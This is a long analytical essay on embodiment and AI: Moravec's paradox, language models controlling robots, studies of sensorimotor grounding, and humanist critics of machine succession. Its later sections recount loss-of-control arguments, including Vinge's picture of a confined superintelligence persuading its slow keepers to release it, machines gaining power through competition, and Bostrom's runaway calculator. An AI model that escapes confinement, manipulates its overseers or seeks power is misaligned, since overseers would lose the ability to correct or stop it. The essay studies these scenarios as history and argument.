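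Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the machinery they use. Abstract reasoning is a recent addition that people do badly, which is why it feels hard. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec 2000) compares calculation to little ripples on the surface of a deep, turbulent pool, which appear only when the turbulence dies down. People calm the pool imperfectly by concentrating, but a machine such as an abacus can calculate without the pool, since "ripples are safer in a shallow pan".

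"Disembodied" fits Moravec's uploading scenario much better than his forecast of robots, though he thought even uploaded people would want a simulated body. He expected the robots to see, move and work in factories. He also regarded perception and movement as most of what a brain does and the hardest part to build, so he probably did not think bodies were unimportant.

Moravec's paradox has held up better than his forecast that machines would acquire abilities in roughly the order animals evolved them. Engineers built machines that reason well while robots still did housework poorly.

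### Intelligence without a body

Companies train large language models mostly on text and code, with images added. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI also lists software engineering and professional computer work among the model's strengths. If intelligence means the ability to solve a wide range of difficult problems, then machines have it without bodies, and the strong claim that intelligence requires a body is false.

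A follower of Dreyfus could reply that such a model draws on an enormous number of solved problems and would fail in an unfamiliar situation. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games, tests this. Players get no instructions and have to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote the rules of each game in its own logical shorthand and used them to plan.

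Dreyfus thought that only a creature with a body could tell what matters in an unfamiliar situation. The model did this in the games using explicit symbols, the method he had considered hopeless. However, the games leave out the time pressure that bodies have to cope with, since the model has unlimited time for each move.

The strong claim can be defended in two ways, but both weaken it considerably. The first is that the models depend on bodies, since people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. This is true, and it may explain much of their success. But it means only that bodies were needed in the past, which would not stop bodiless machines from taking over work from people now. The second is that any system that acts and gets a response has a kind of body, even if it only types commands. On that definition the claim could hardly be false, and it would not rule out any machine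 anyone has proposed.

### A language model in a robot's body

Some researchers have given language models robot bodies to control. In April 2022 a team at Google introduced SayCan, in which a language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps, beginning with finding a rag, and other software moved the robot. A year later Google trained a model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output the gripper's position directly. Williams (2026) recounts this history in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* and reports that in September hobbyists and researchers found that GPT-6 Astra could specify a gripper's exact movements itself. An OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and its fifth painting of the Golden Gate Bridge was very good.

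Earlier models had done much worse. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study published in July, found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. None of them got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. The best completed 5.5 percent of a set of kitchen tasks with a robot arm. The researchers had to pause the simulation while the models thought, because balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second and the models could produce fewer than one every two seconds.

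In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put several newer models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included loading a dishwasher, watering plants and playing a melody on a toy piano. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

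GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. But in 90 attempts the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. This is roughly what Moravec's paradox would predict, since a small child can put clothes in a washing machine but can't add on an abacus.

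The practice rule makes this trial especially relevant to Dreyfus, who thought that people can't reduce bodily skill to instructions. The models could carry what they learned in practice into the test only as written notes and code, which were enough for a melody but not for laundry.

These results come from a simulation, and real robots are harder to control. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second among all systems for controlling robots, ahead of every system designed for the purpose. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about half an hour and $115 worth of computation. GPT-6 Astra pauses for much less time than Moravec's cart did, but a Yale doctoral student told Williams that it was "not very useful"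 for robotics yet, because it stops for seconds at a time to think.

The rate of improvement matters more than the present cost. Playground calculates that the leading system's odds of beating a fixed 2024 rival doubled every five months for two years, and have doubled every five weeks since September 2026. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, but at the slower pace it would finish only about a quarter. The faster pace has lasted only three months, which is a short period to base a year's projection on.

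The newest models' skill at controlling robots may not come from text alone. Across 21 language models, Playground found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception, since its odds of outscoring a rival at robot control are about nine times what its coding scores predict. Playground's explanation, which can't be confirmed from public results, is that companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If that is right, these models have had some practice at being in a body, though nothing comparable to a childhood.

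Household robots from specialist companies have also improved faster than expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 everyday challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt, which he expected to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Moravec's paradox may therefore describe the order in which machines gain abilities rather than a permanent limit.

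### What text leaves out

The strong claim has survived as a claim about meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews the debate that followed. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, so a model can learn important aspects of it from text. The review takes a position between these, that a model can learn from text how concepts relate and combine, but that the text does not contain the things the concepts refer to.

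This would explain why mathematics suits language models so well, since most of mathematics consists of relations. It also suggests that a text-only model should know how "lemon" relates to "sour" and "lime" but, having no body, be weakest on what people learn from tasting a lemon and seldom write down.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and four language models rated 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two collections covering more than 4,000 people, and the models answered the same questions. Seven questions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture, did not mention a particular sense or movement. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a given sense, including sensations inside the body. The other five asked about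 actions with the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head, such as how much a person experiences "flower" by moving the torso.

Because people's ratings differ, Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. On seven questions that involved no particular sense or movement, the four models reached the human level in 16 of 28 comparisons. They did so in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those successes were GPT-4's. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's median correlation with the average human rating was 0.77 on the questions that did not involve a particular sense or movement and 0.57 on those that did.

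GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. This fits the idea that a model gains humanlike concepts as it gains senses. But companies disclose little about how they train their models, and GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because people learn about it mainly by moving, or because they write about it less.

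The four models are old by 2026 standards. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 later ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". Psychologists had asked people to list whatever came to mind for each word, and had sorted the answers by whether they concerned the senses and movement, feelings, social life or verbal associations. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer feelings. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

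The gap nearly closed when the researchers asked the models directly. They had models rate 751 nouns for their connection with emotion, touch, morality and other qualities. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 between people, and on this task larger models did do better. So the newer models can predict a good deal about how people feel about words, but their answers rarely include it unprompted. Training may explain some of this, because companies train chat models to give clear, informative answers, and a definition of justice sounds more informative than a memory of being treated unfairly. The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from that training and how much from the lack of a body.

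The findings of Chlapanis and colleagues also give reason to doubt that language models have already mastered emotion. GPT-4 matched people on emotional ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues, but a model that is given a rating scale doesn't have to work out what to consider. Both results are consistent with a mind that has learned about human experience from outside.

In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of the senses and movements connected with words. They then compared how the model and people arranged a set of English words by those qualities. The match rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after the training. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match on the English words to 0.577, and a model trained only on the senses also improved somewhat on movement.

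This is a problem for anyone who thinks only a body can supply such knowledge, since the model acquired it from data. But the knowledge was narrow. Training the model on questions and answers instead of ratings barely improved its ratings. The model had apparently learned to predict human raters, which is much less than learning what a lemon tastes like. The study also casts some doubt on the importance of images. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, yet before the extra training its vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

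Other researchers emphasise how much can be learned from language alone. People born blind use colour words much as sighted people do. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far sensory experience is already part of language. Qiu (2025) found that a model trained to predict text can develop a humanlike structure of concepts that matches people's judgements and brain activity. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) cites evidence that a simple mathematical conversion turns a text-only model's representations into those of a model trained on images. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article in the form of a dialogue with ChatGPT, suggests that large-scale regularities in language may make up for some of what the models lack.

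This evidence is consistent with a modest form of the weak claim. Text gives a model a great deal of what people know, and the differences between models and people are largest where the theory predicts, in movement, the senses and the spontaneous use of feeling. But these differences are partial, and some shrink with better training. The experiments also don't test the claim on uploaded minds, the case that prompted Hayles to write her book, because a language model learns from what many people wrote, while an uploaded mind would be a copy of one person.

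### Hayles's revised view

Hayles herself now counts language models as thinking in a broad sense. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she argued that cognition doesn't require consciousness. According to unSILOed Podcast's *Bacteria to AI*, her criteria are that a cognitive system senses, interprets, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns. She thinks large language models meet these criteria, as do plants and bacteria. A falling rock doesn't, because it has no choices to make, and neither does a machine that only follows a fixed mechanism. This extends her 1999 argument that consciousness gets credit for what the rest of the mind does.

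She still thinks that bodies shape thought. Interviewed by Damiani in *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), she pointed out that people fit their words to their breathing, and that a reader has to speak a poem, aloud or silently, to feel its force. A language model produces human language without breathing. She concluded that it has "no idea" what speaking words does to people's emotions, and compared dealing with it to communicating with aliens. She added that a robot body would give it sensory information it has so far lacked.

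On the podcast she used the biologist's word "umwelt", the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it, to describe the difference. People can imagine a bat's umwelt only from inside their own. Language models, she said, have their own "conceptual environment". They can see the human umwelt from outside and tell people about it, which had never happened before. On this account, models share human language but only partly share the world it describes.

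The experiments support this picture better than they support her remark about emotions. A model that rates the emotional tone of thousands of words about as people do captures some information about how words affect them. It seems not to use that information routinely without a prompt, which is a subtler difference than the one she described.

Hayles also told Damiani that language models have "a completely different form of embodiment", whereas in 1999 she had complained of information losing its body. The new phrase is more accurate, since the models run on physical machines. But if every computer has a form of embodiment, the word no longer distinguishes the minds she worried about from any others, and we have to ask instead what each body contributes.

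Her best observation on the podcast was that people begin immersed in an environment and work their way up to abstraction, while computers began with abstraction and are moving towards immersion as engineers add sensors and limbs. That describes the years since 1999 better than Moravec's progression from reptile to human does. She added that computers also seem to be acquiring the purpose of all organisms, to survive. This is much more speculative, since a camera and a pair of hands do not by themselves make a machine want to go on existing.

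### Competing without resembling

The weak claim may not be much reassurance to people worried about their jobs, because a machine that has never felt hunger or pain can still replace them if its results are good enough. An employer who needs a program or a proof pays for one that works, whatever went on in the mind that produced it. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and armies employed people, many of them women, to do long calculations by hand. Electronic computers replaced them, even though the machines did arithmetic very differently and had no understanding of what the numbers were for.

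The difference can even be an advantage. Moravec's image of the pool suggests that a machine has no instincts or distractions to disturb its calculations. GPT-6 Astra finished unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people while using a private notation for the rules, which few human players would have bothered to write.

Many jobs depend on knowing what bodies are like and how people feel. For much of that work, such as writing an advertisement or advising a patient about pain, predicting human reactions accurately may be enough, and the rating experiments suggest that models are getting close to doing so. Physical work is harder for them, but they don't have to do it directly. Berman and colleagues found that language models do better when they supervise a robot's existing control software than when they move its joints themselves. A model with access to money could also pay people to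 do the physical work.

Resemblance to humans still matters to people who want the company of someone who has lived a human life, as friends and mourners often do. It also matters to anyone deciding whether machine successors would be a good thing. Machines' ability to do people's work is no evidence for Moravec's assumption that they would share people's values.

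## What did the critics see about the danger, and what did they miss?

Machines could replace humanity in at least three ways. People might choose to be replaced because they admire the machines or hope to become them. Competition might lead to replacement without anyone choosing it, as cheaper and faster machines take over people's work and then their income and influence. Or machines might gain power over the future against people's wishes, which AI researchers call loss of control.

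The routes can combine. Admirers of machines may build them quickly, rivals may feel they have to keep up, and everybody else may come to depend on systems that nobody can safely switch off. But each route calls for a different remedy. Changing people's minds can prevent replacement by choice. Preventing replacement through competition takes laws or agreements that bind the competitors, because competition could continue even if most people disliked the result. Preventing loss of control also takes engineers who can build machines that people can understand, correct and stop.

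The critics of the 1990s wrote mostly about choice, less about competition, and very little about loss of control, though Hayles mentioned it.

### The harms they named

Noble used the strongest word when he called the religion of technology "a menace". In the conclusion of *The Religion of Technology*, which Stalder quotes in his review, he argued that people who hope to rise above mortal life give no lasting weight to the needs of mortals or of the earth. He thought the danger came from engineers and the institutions that pay them. Stalder adds that technology "has spun out of control", but he means that unexamined motives drive it, and the machines in this account still do what their owners want.

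MIT Technology Review's *Lost in Cyberspace* (1997), a favourable review of Dery's *Escape Velocity*, quotes his fear that techno-utopian fantasies would turn attention away from "the devastation of nature, the unraveling of the social fabric" and the gap between a technical elite and people on the minimum wage. He also told Lovink that corporate lobbyists were by then writing laws themselves, so it mattered which futurists had their ear. The fear of machines does appear in *Escape Velocity*, but as a theme of cyberpunk music, alongside social control and loathing of the body. According to the review, the songs were often about "the fear of being superseded by machines", and Dery was studying what such themes revealed about the culture.

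In her 1992 article Midgley argued that physicists' dreams of the far future are worth worrying about because journalists and science fiction writers spread them, and because a world-picture influences people even if they don't quite believe it. She thought a properly scientific attitude would focus above all on politics and power, including the relation between scientists and "their paymasters". In *Heaven and Earth* (2001) she added a harm to other living things, writing that the physicists who set their cosmic drama in outer space treat "the Earth and its fauna as more or less obsolete and expendable". She came closer to discussing the machines themselves in *Science as Salvation*, where she denied that the cure for scientists' love of drama was to let machines without human weaknesses "do our thinking for us". But she was discussing whether scientists can be impartial, not who would be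 in charge.

Hayles came closest to discussing loss of control. In the last chapter of *How We Became Posthuman*, she explained that Moravec and others expected intelligent machines to literally displace humans as the dominant form of life. She also quoted Warren McCulloch, who in old age called man about the nastiest of the animals and saw no reason why machines shouldn't take over and enslave people if the machines could have more fun.

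She answered it by arguing that people and machines have different bodies, which limits how smoothly they can combine. Machines had already displaced some people in factories, and she concluded that the terror remains but becomes less about apocalypse and more about gradual social change. She ends the book by hoping for versions of the posthuman that favour "the long-range survival of humans" and of other life-forms, including artificial ones.

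Her argument counts against a complete merger of people and machines, but not against machines replacing people. Horses and tractors also had very different bodies, and tractors still replaced horses. An employer or an army that finds people hard to combine with its machines has a reason to use fewer people.

Hayles made a related point in *An interview/dialogue with Albert Borgmann and N. Katherine Hayles* (1999). Borgmann, a philosopher of technology, thought the main danger was people letting cyberspace absorb their lives. Hayles said that as people come to share their thinking with machines, "humans no longer control all the parameters", and in some cases, such as automated weapons, they don't control the crucial ones. She gave the example of the X-29, a fighter jet so unstable that no pilot could fly it unaided. Three onboard computers ran the same software and voted on what to do, and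 the plane did whatever at least two of them agreed on.

She recommended caution instead of alarm, and compared computers to fire, which sometimes escapes and kills people but which nobody would now give up. She added that a society can become so dependent on a technology that it can't renounce it "without catastrophic loss". Fire is a poor comparison for the machines Moravec described, because it doesn't make plans or anticipate people's efforts to control it.

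### What they saw clearly

Moravec's forecast was mostly about what would happen, but it also contained a judgement that the disappearance of people would not matter if something cleverer carried on. The arithmetic about computing power does not support that judgement. Dery drew it out of Moravec in conversation, and Noble and Midgley found similar ones in other writers.

In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, Moravec admitted that even people who uploaded themselves would be immortal only temporarily, because competition would in time make each of them "a completely changed being". The chief benefit of uploading, he wrote, was "to temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans". Uploading would therefore only delay the end of people who chose it as a way to survive the machines.

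Someone could argue for the judgement instead of assuming it. If machines had far richer lives than people, a world of machines might contain more good than a human one. McCulloch's remark about fun hints at this argument. But it works only if machines have experiences and those experiences are good, and Moravec's scheme gave no reason to expect either after long competition. The argument also ignores what people would lose, and they need not agree to be replaced just because their successors would enjoy the world more.

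The critics also doubted that this succession was inevitable. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer whom Dery listed with Moravec, made the best case that it was. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But this depends on how rivals behave, and rivals can sometimes make agreements. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 both signed a treaty that banned them. The Soviet government then secretly enlarged its programme, as Vinge would have predicted. So governments did have a choice, but it took more than one of them to make it, and none could be sure what the others were doing.

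Vinge didn't think everything was fixed. He compared the change to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and said that "we are the initiators" and could still choose better or worse starting conditions. Midgley's complaint about prophets who call their preferred future inevitable does not really apply to him.

Third, the critics noticed how forecasters used the pronoun "we". In her 2008 essay for Metanexus, Hayles observed that transhumanists assume "we" will be citizens of the future they describe, even though they also expect a complete break with the past. Charles Rubin, a political scientist, asked in an essay for The New Atlantis whether "we" included a Chinese peasant. He thought the forecasters had imagined a world that people like themselves would enjoy. He retold a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and, when God grants his dearest wish, goes on being a carter in the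 World to Come.

In Moravec's account, a patient on the operating table consents by holding down a button, but nobody asks humanity to consent to the wider change. Voters could tax the robot companies, but they never vote on whether to have successors.

### People who defend replacement now

In the 1990s the critics could seem to be making too much of a few eccentrics. Since then, more prominent people have defended replacement. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* he quoted Moravec's advice that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that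 they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He suggested that people could regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", helped to write the 2022 principles of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technical progress, which include having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". By Elon Musk's account, reported in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him, Larry Page, a founder of Google, told Musk that machines surpassing people would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused him of favouring his own species. In June 2025 *Wired* reported on a San Francisco symposium about the "worthy successor", the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella's name for an AI so valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future. Faggella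 does not want companies to race towards one before anybody knows how to build it.

These statements show that the critics did not invent the view, though not how common it is, and Faggella's position is much more cautious than Verdon's. Sutton's argument also repeats the step that the critics had found in Moravec. Sutton's four premises, if true, show that machines will probably gain power, but not that anyone should be proud of it. He told Patel that he wanted any change to be voluntary, but a change that will happen whether or not people agree to it can hardly be voluntary.

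### A warning in print

The critics treated machine succession mainly as a fantasy and asked what it revealed about the people who held it. They therefore had little reason to ask whether machines might take over even if nobody wanted them to, though writers they had read, or who were well known in the field, had already raised that possibility.

In a 1951 talk Alan Turing said that once machines could think, people should expect them to take control eventually. He referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken. Norbert Wiener, the subject of one of Hayles's chapters, warned in 1960 that people who start a fast machine they can't interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Even J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, enthusiasts for artificial life who expected the field to produce humanity's successors,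 wrote in the early 1990s that these successors might be cold and malevolent if their creators failed.

Vinge's essay was the fullest warning. He wrote it for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and said he would be surprised if machines of greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such machines would improve themselves or design better ones, and that each step would take less time than the last. He quoted the British statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Vinge thought Good had overlooked the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

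Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines or building rules into them, and Vinge objected to both ideas. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the keepers' time. Within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would lead them to let him out. Vinge also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

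This second argument links competition to loss of control. Builders may know how to make a safe machine and still not build it, because a rival's unsafe machine would outcompete it. Better engineering might therefore not be enough.

Vinge wrote that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," but he wasn't sure it was the worst. An advanced machine civilisation might still need minds of roughly human ability as parts of larger systems, and reduce them to a single narrow task. Some could be more like whales than humans, and others so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital.

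Dery had placed Vinge among the prophets of the ejector seat, along with Drexler, who according to Vinge agreed that superhuman machines threatened the human status quo. The label fits Vinge badly, because it describes people who plan to leave, and he was asking whether anyone would survive. The title of his essay promised advice on "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and he admitted that he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

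In 2008 Hayles introduced her argument about reproduction by quoting Vinge's sentence about the "imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence," but her essay leaves out his warning about extinction. She discussed the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as something that happens in novels, such as Dick's story of androids who outlast a humanity ruined by its own environmental folly. In his notes for a talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge had written that the change "could be catastrophic" and asked what people could do to make the bad versions less likely.

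In 2008 she doubted that governments should outlaw developments such as human cloning, and wanted people to use science fiction to imagine the future they hoped for "as fully as we can". Midgley's remedy was a better picture of how mind and body belong together. Dery's proposal was more political. He wanted a "progressive, pragmatic futurism" and mocked business writers for treating government regulation as an inconvenience, but his rules would have restrained companies rather than machines. None of these proposals would help much against a machine that pursued the wrong goal, because its behaviour needn't depend on what people imagine or who owns the company that built it.

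Hayles's later work emphasised partnership with intelligent machines. Weiss had already noticed that Hayles would let these machines make sophisticated judgements when they could do so more accurately than people, and that she wanted partnership to replace the human wish for mastery. In IAI News' *The end of being human*, Hayles calls these partnerships cognitive assemblages and compares them to symbiosis. Her example comes from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, descend from independent organisms that another cell absorbed and only partly digested.

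Vinge too had cited Margulis, to support his hope that people might share in the new intelligence by joining themselves to computers. But mitochondria are also an example of what he feared. Although they have survived for well over a billion years, they can't live alone, and each does a narrow job for a larger organism. Symbiosis can preserve a species' descendants without leaving them any say in what happens.

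### Joy, Lanier and Rubin

Three other writers took the forecasts literally soon after the critics' books appeared. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had assumed that conscious robots were science fiction until he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described reading a passage in Kurzweil's new book about how people might lose control without any machine seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until the decisions were too complex for people to make and turning off the machines would "amount to suicide". Joy turned the page and discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends.

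Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but admitted he saw some merit in the reasoning of that passage. Hayles had described the same dependence on machines a year earlier, as a reason not to panic. Joy and Hayles agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether a society should let itself reach the point where it can't turn back.

Kaczynski had also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He thought a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. It might kill the others, reduce their birth rate, or keep them healthy and harmlessly occupied, like domestic animals. This was close to Dery's subject, since keeping machines under human control doesn't settle which humans control them.

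Joy found support in Moravec's work for the fear that robots would outcompete people. In Moravec's account, after a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, robot companies would likewise compete for matter, energy and space, and drive prices so high that people could not afford to live. He thought governments could hold this off "perhaps for a long while" by taxing the robots.

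Joy's worry about self-replication went further. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine could make copies of itself. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether. When he told the computer designer Danny Hillis about his fears, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was probably right about how people would feel, but that doesn't make the result any better.

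Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped popularise virtual reality, answered the same forecasts in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He called the belief that computers would soon become the masters of matter and life "cybernetic totalism". He doubted that computers would take over, because hardware kept improving but software stayed fragile and got harder to manage as it grew. He feared instead that technology would widen the gap between the very rich and everyone else until they were almost different species. He also wrote that treating technology as if it were autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because it let people abandon responsibility.

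Lanier's argument about software no longer holds, because engineers now train neural networks instead of writing every rule by hand, and some of the resulting systems are good programmers. His point about responsibility is still sound, but it concerns who is to blame. A machine can do something none of its builders intended, and holding them responsible would not stop it.

Rubin, writing in 2003, called Moravec and Kurzweil "extinctionists" and refused to rely on the argument that their plans were technically impossible. He said critics who did so were betting that they knew the limits of human ingenuity. If people chose to be replaced, he argued, they would be relying on a false description, because nobody can know what would seem good to the successors. He compared people trying to imagine the successors' world with a lemur trying to imagine a good human life.

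If replacement came through competition, Rubin saw no reason for people to help the machines, since nothing in the theory of evolution obliges a species to commit suicide. Moravec expected his robots to treat people as parents, but Rubin asked why "prey" would not be a more likely word, since human morality developed to suit human nature and machines would not share it. Kurzweil had estimated that about half of the machines' computing power would go to security, which did not suggest a peaceful world. Rubin mentioned Butler's idea that the time to act might be before the machines show everything they can do.

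Rubin's essay is therefore the best evidence that a humanist critic could see all three dangers. But his remedy was much like the others'. He saw little promise in limiting the power of computers, because people relied on them too heavily. He hoped instead that a richer understanding of human life would make machines seem less like equals. That might make people less willing to let machines replace them, but it would do little about the hostile machines he had just described.

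### In defence of the critics

The critics' best excuse is that they were busy with harms that had already happened. Dery wrote about poor old people in Los Angeles, and Noble about work that machines and managers had already taken from people. When Dery was writing, no robot could do ordinary housework, and only a few thousand people read *Extropy*. A writer interested in machine takeover in 1996 would have had almost nothing to study except predictions.

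A warning about powerful machines can also help the people who sell them. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into threats. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is hard to think of another industry whose leaders have advertised their product this way. Earlier that year, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had responded to a public letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said its talk of imagined future minds distracted from harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

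Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more than catastrophe did throughout. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations spend their money, which worried Gebru and Bender at least as much.

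The suspicion about flattery has a similar limit. Some warnings do help companies, but others call for governments to shut down the companies' projects. A company that boasts of building something dangerous may also be right about the danger.

The critics' dislike of apocalyptic language also made it harder to assess the danger. In *AI vs IQ*, a review of a book on the singularity, Stephen Cave recalled that he "used to be a sceptic" largely because of the "quasi-religious awe" around the idea. That awe tells a reader something about the believers, but not how great the danger is.

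### What the writers on AI risk replied

The people who developed the modern argument about loss of control came from the circles that the critics were attacking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the Extropians' discussions as a teenager, at first wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible because he assumed that a clever enough mind would work out the right thing to do. In a series of essays in 2008, he described abandoning this assumption in the early 2000s, when he decided that a machine could have any goal, however intelligent it was. Midgley and Rubin had attacked the same assumption in Moravec, but Yudkowsky went on to conclude that somebody had to work out how to give machines good goals before building them.

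In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky replied to literary critics by imagining a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic might call the book apocalyptic, or a sign that its author couldn't cope with a complex society. Yudkowsky said that might be a fair review, but anyone who wants to know how often asteroids hit the Earth has to study astronomy, and "no amount of literary criticism can put a number on it". He advised anyone who suspects that a belief has psychological causes to look first for the factual errors it has led to, because the psychology hardly matters if there are none.

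This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses the danger because of the people who talk about it, but a weaker reply to the critics' books. Midgley, Noble and Dery were mostly attacking a hope, and facts alone can't settle whether a hope is worth having. Yudkowsky's rule also depends on people being able to check the facts, which they often can't do with forecasts about AI.

He also disputed the idea that fiction could prepare people for the future. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) he argued that a novelist chooses each detail for the sake of the story, so a film about killer robots is no evidence about whether robots will kill. Worse, people who have seen the film start from its picture of the future and adjust from there. Blackford's objection to Hayles was similar, although Hayles was using novels to find neglected questions.

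Yudkowsky also saw danger in the difference between humans and machines, which Hayles had found reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) he argued that human minds are all very alike because they share a brain design, so people wrongly expect a machine to have something like human motives. A machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it could use the atoms people are made of for something else. If a machine's mind differs deeply from a human one, as the weak claim about embodiment holds, its builders have less reason to trust their guesses about what it will do.

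Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the threats to humanity in *Existential Risks* (2002). In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Moravec had described nearly the same event, machines turning the universe into computers, as a triumph.

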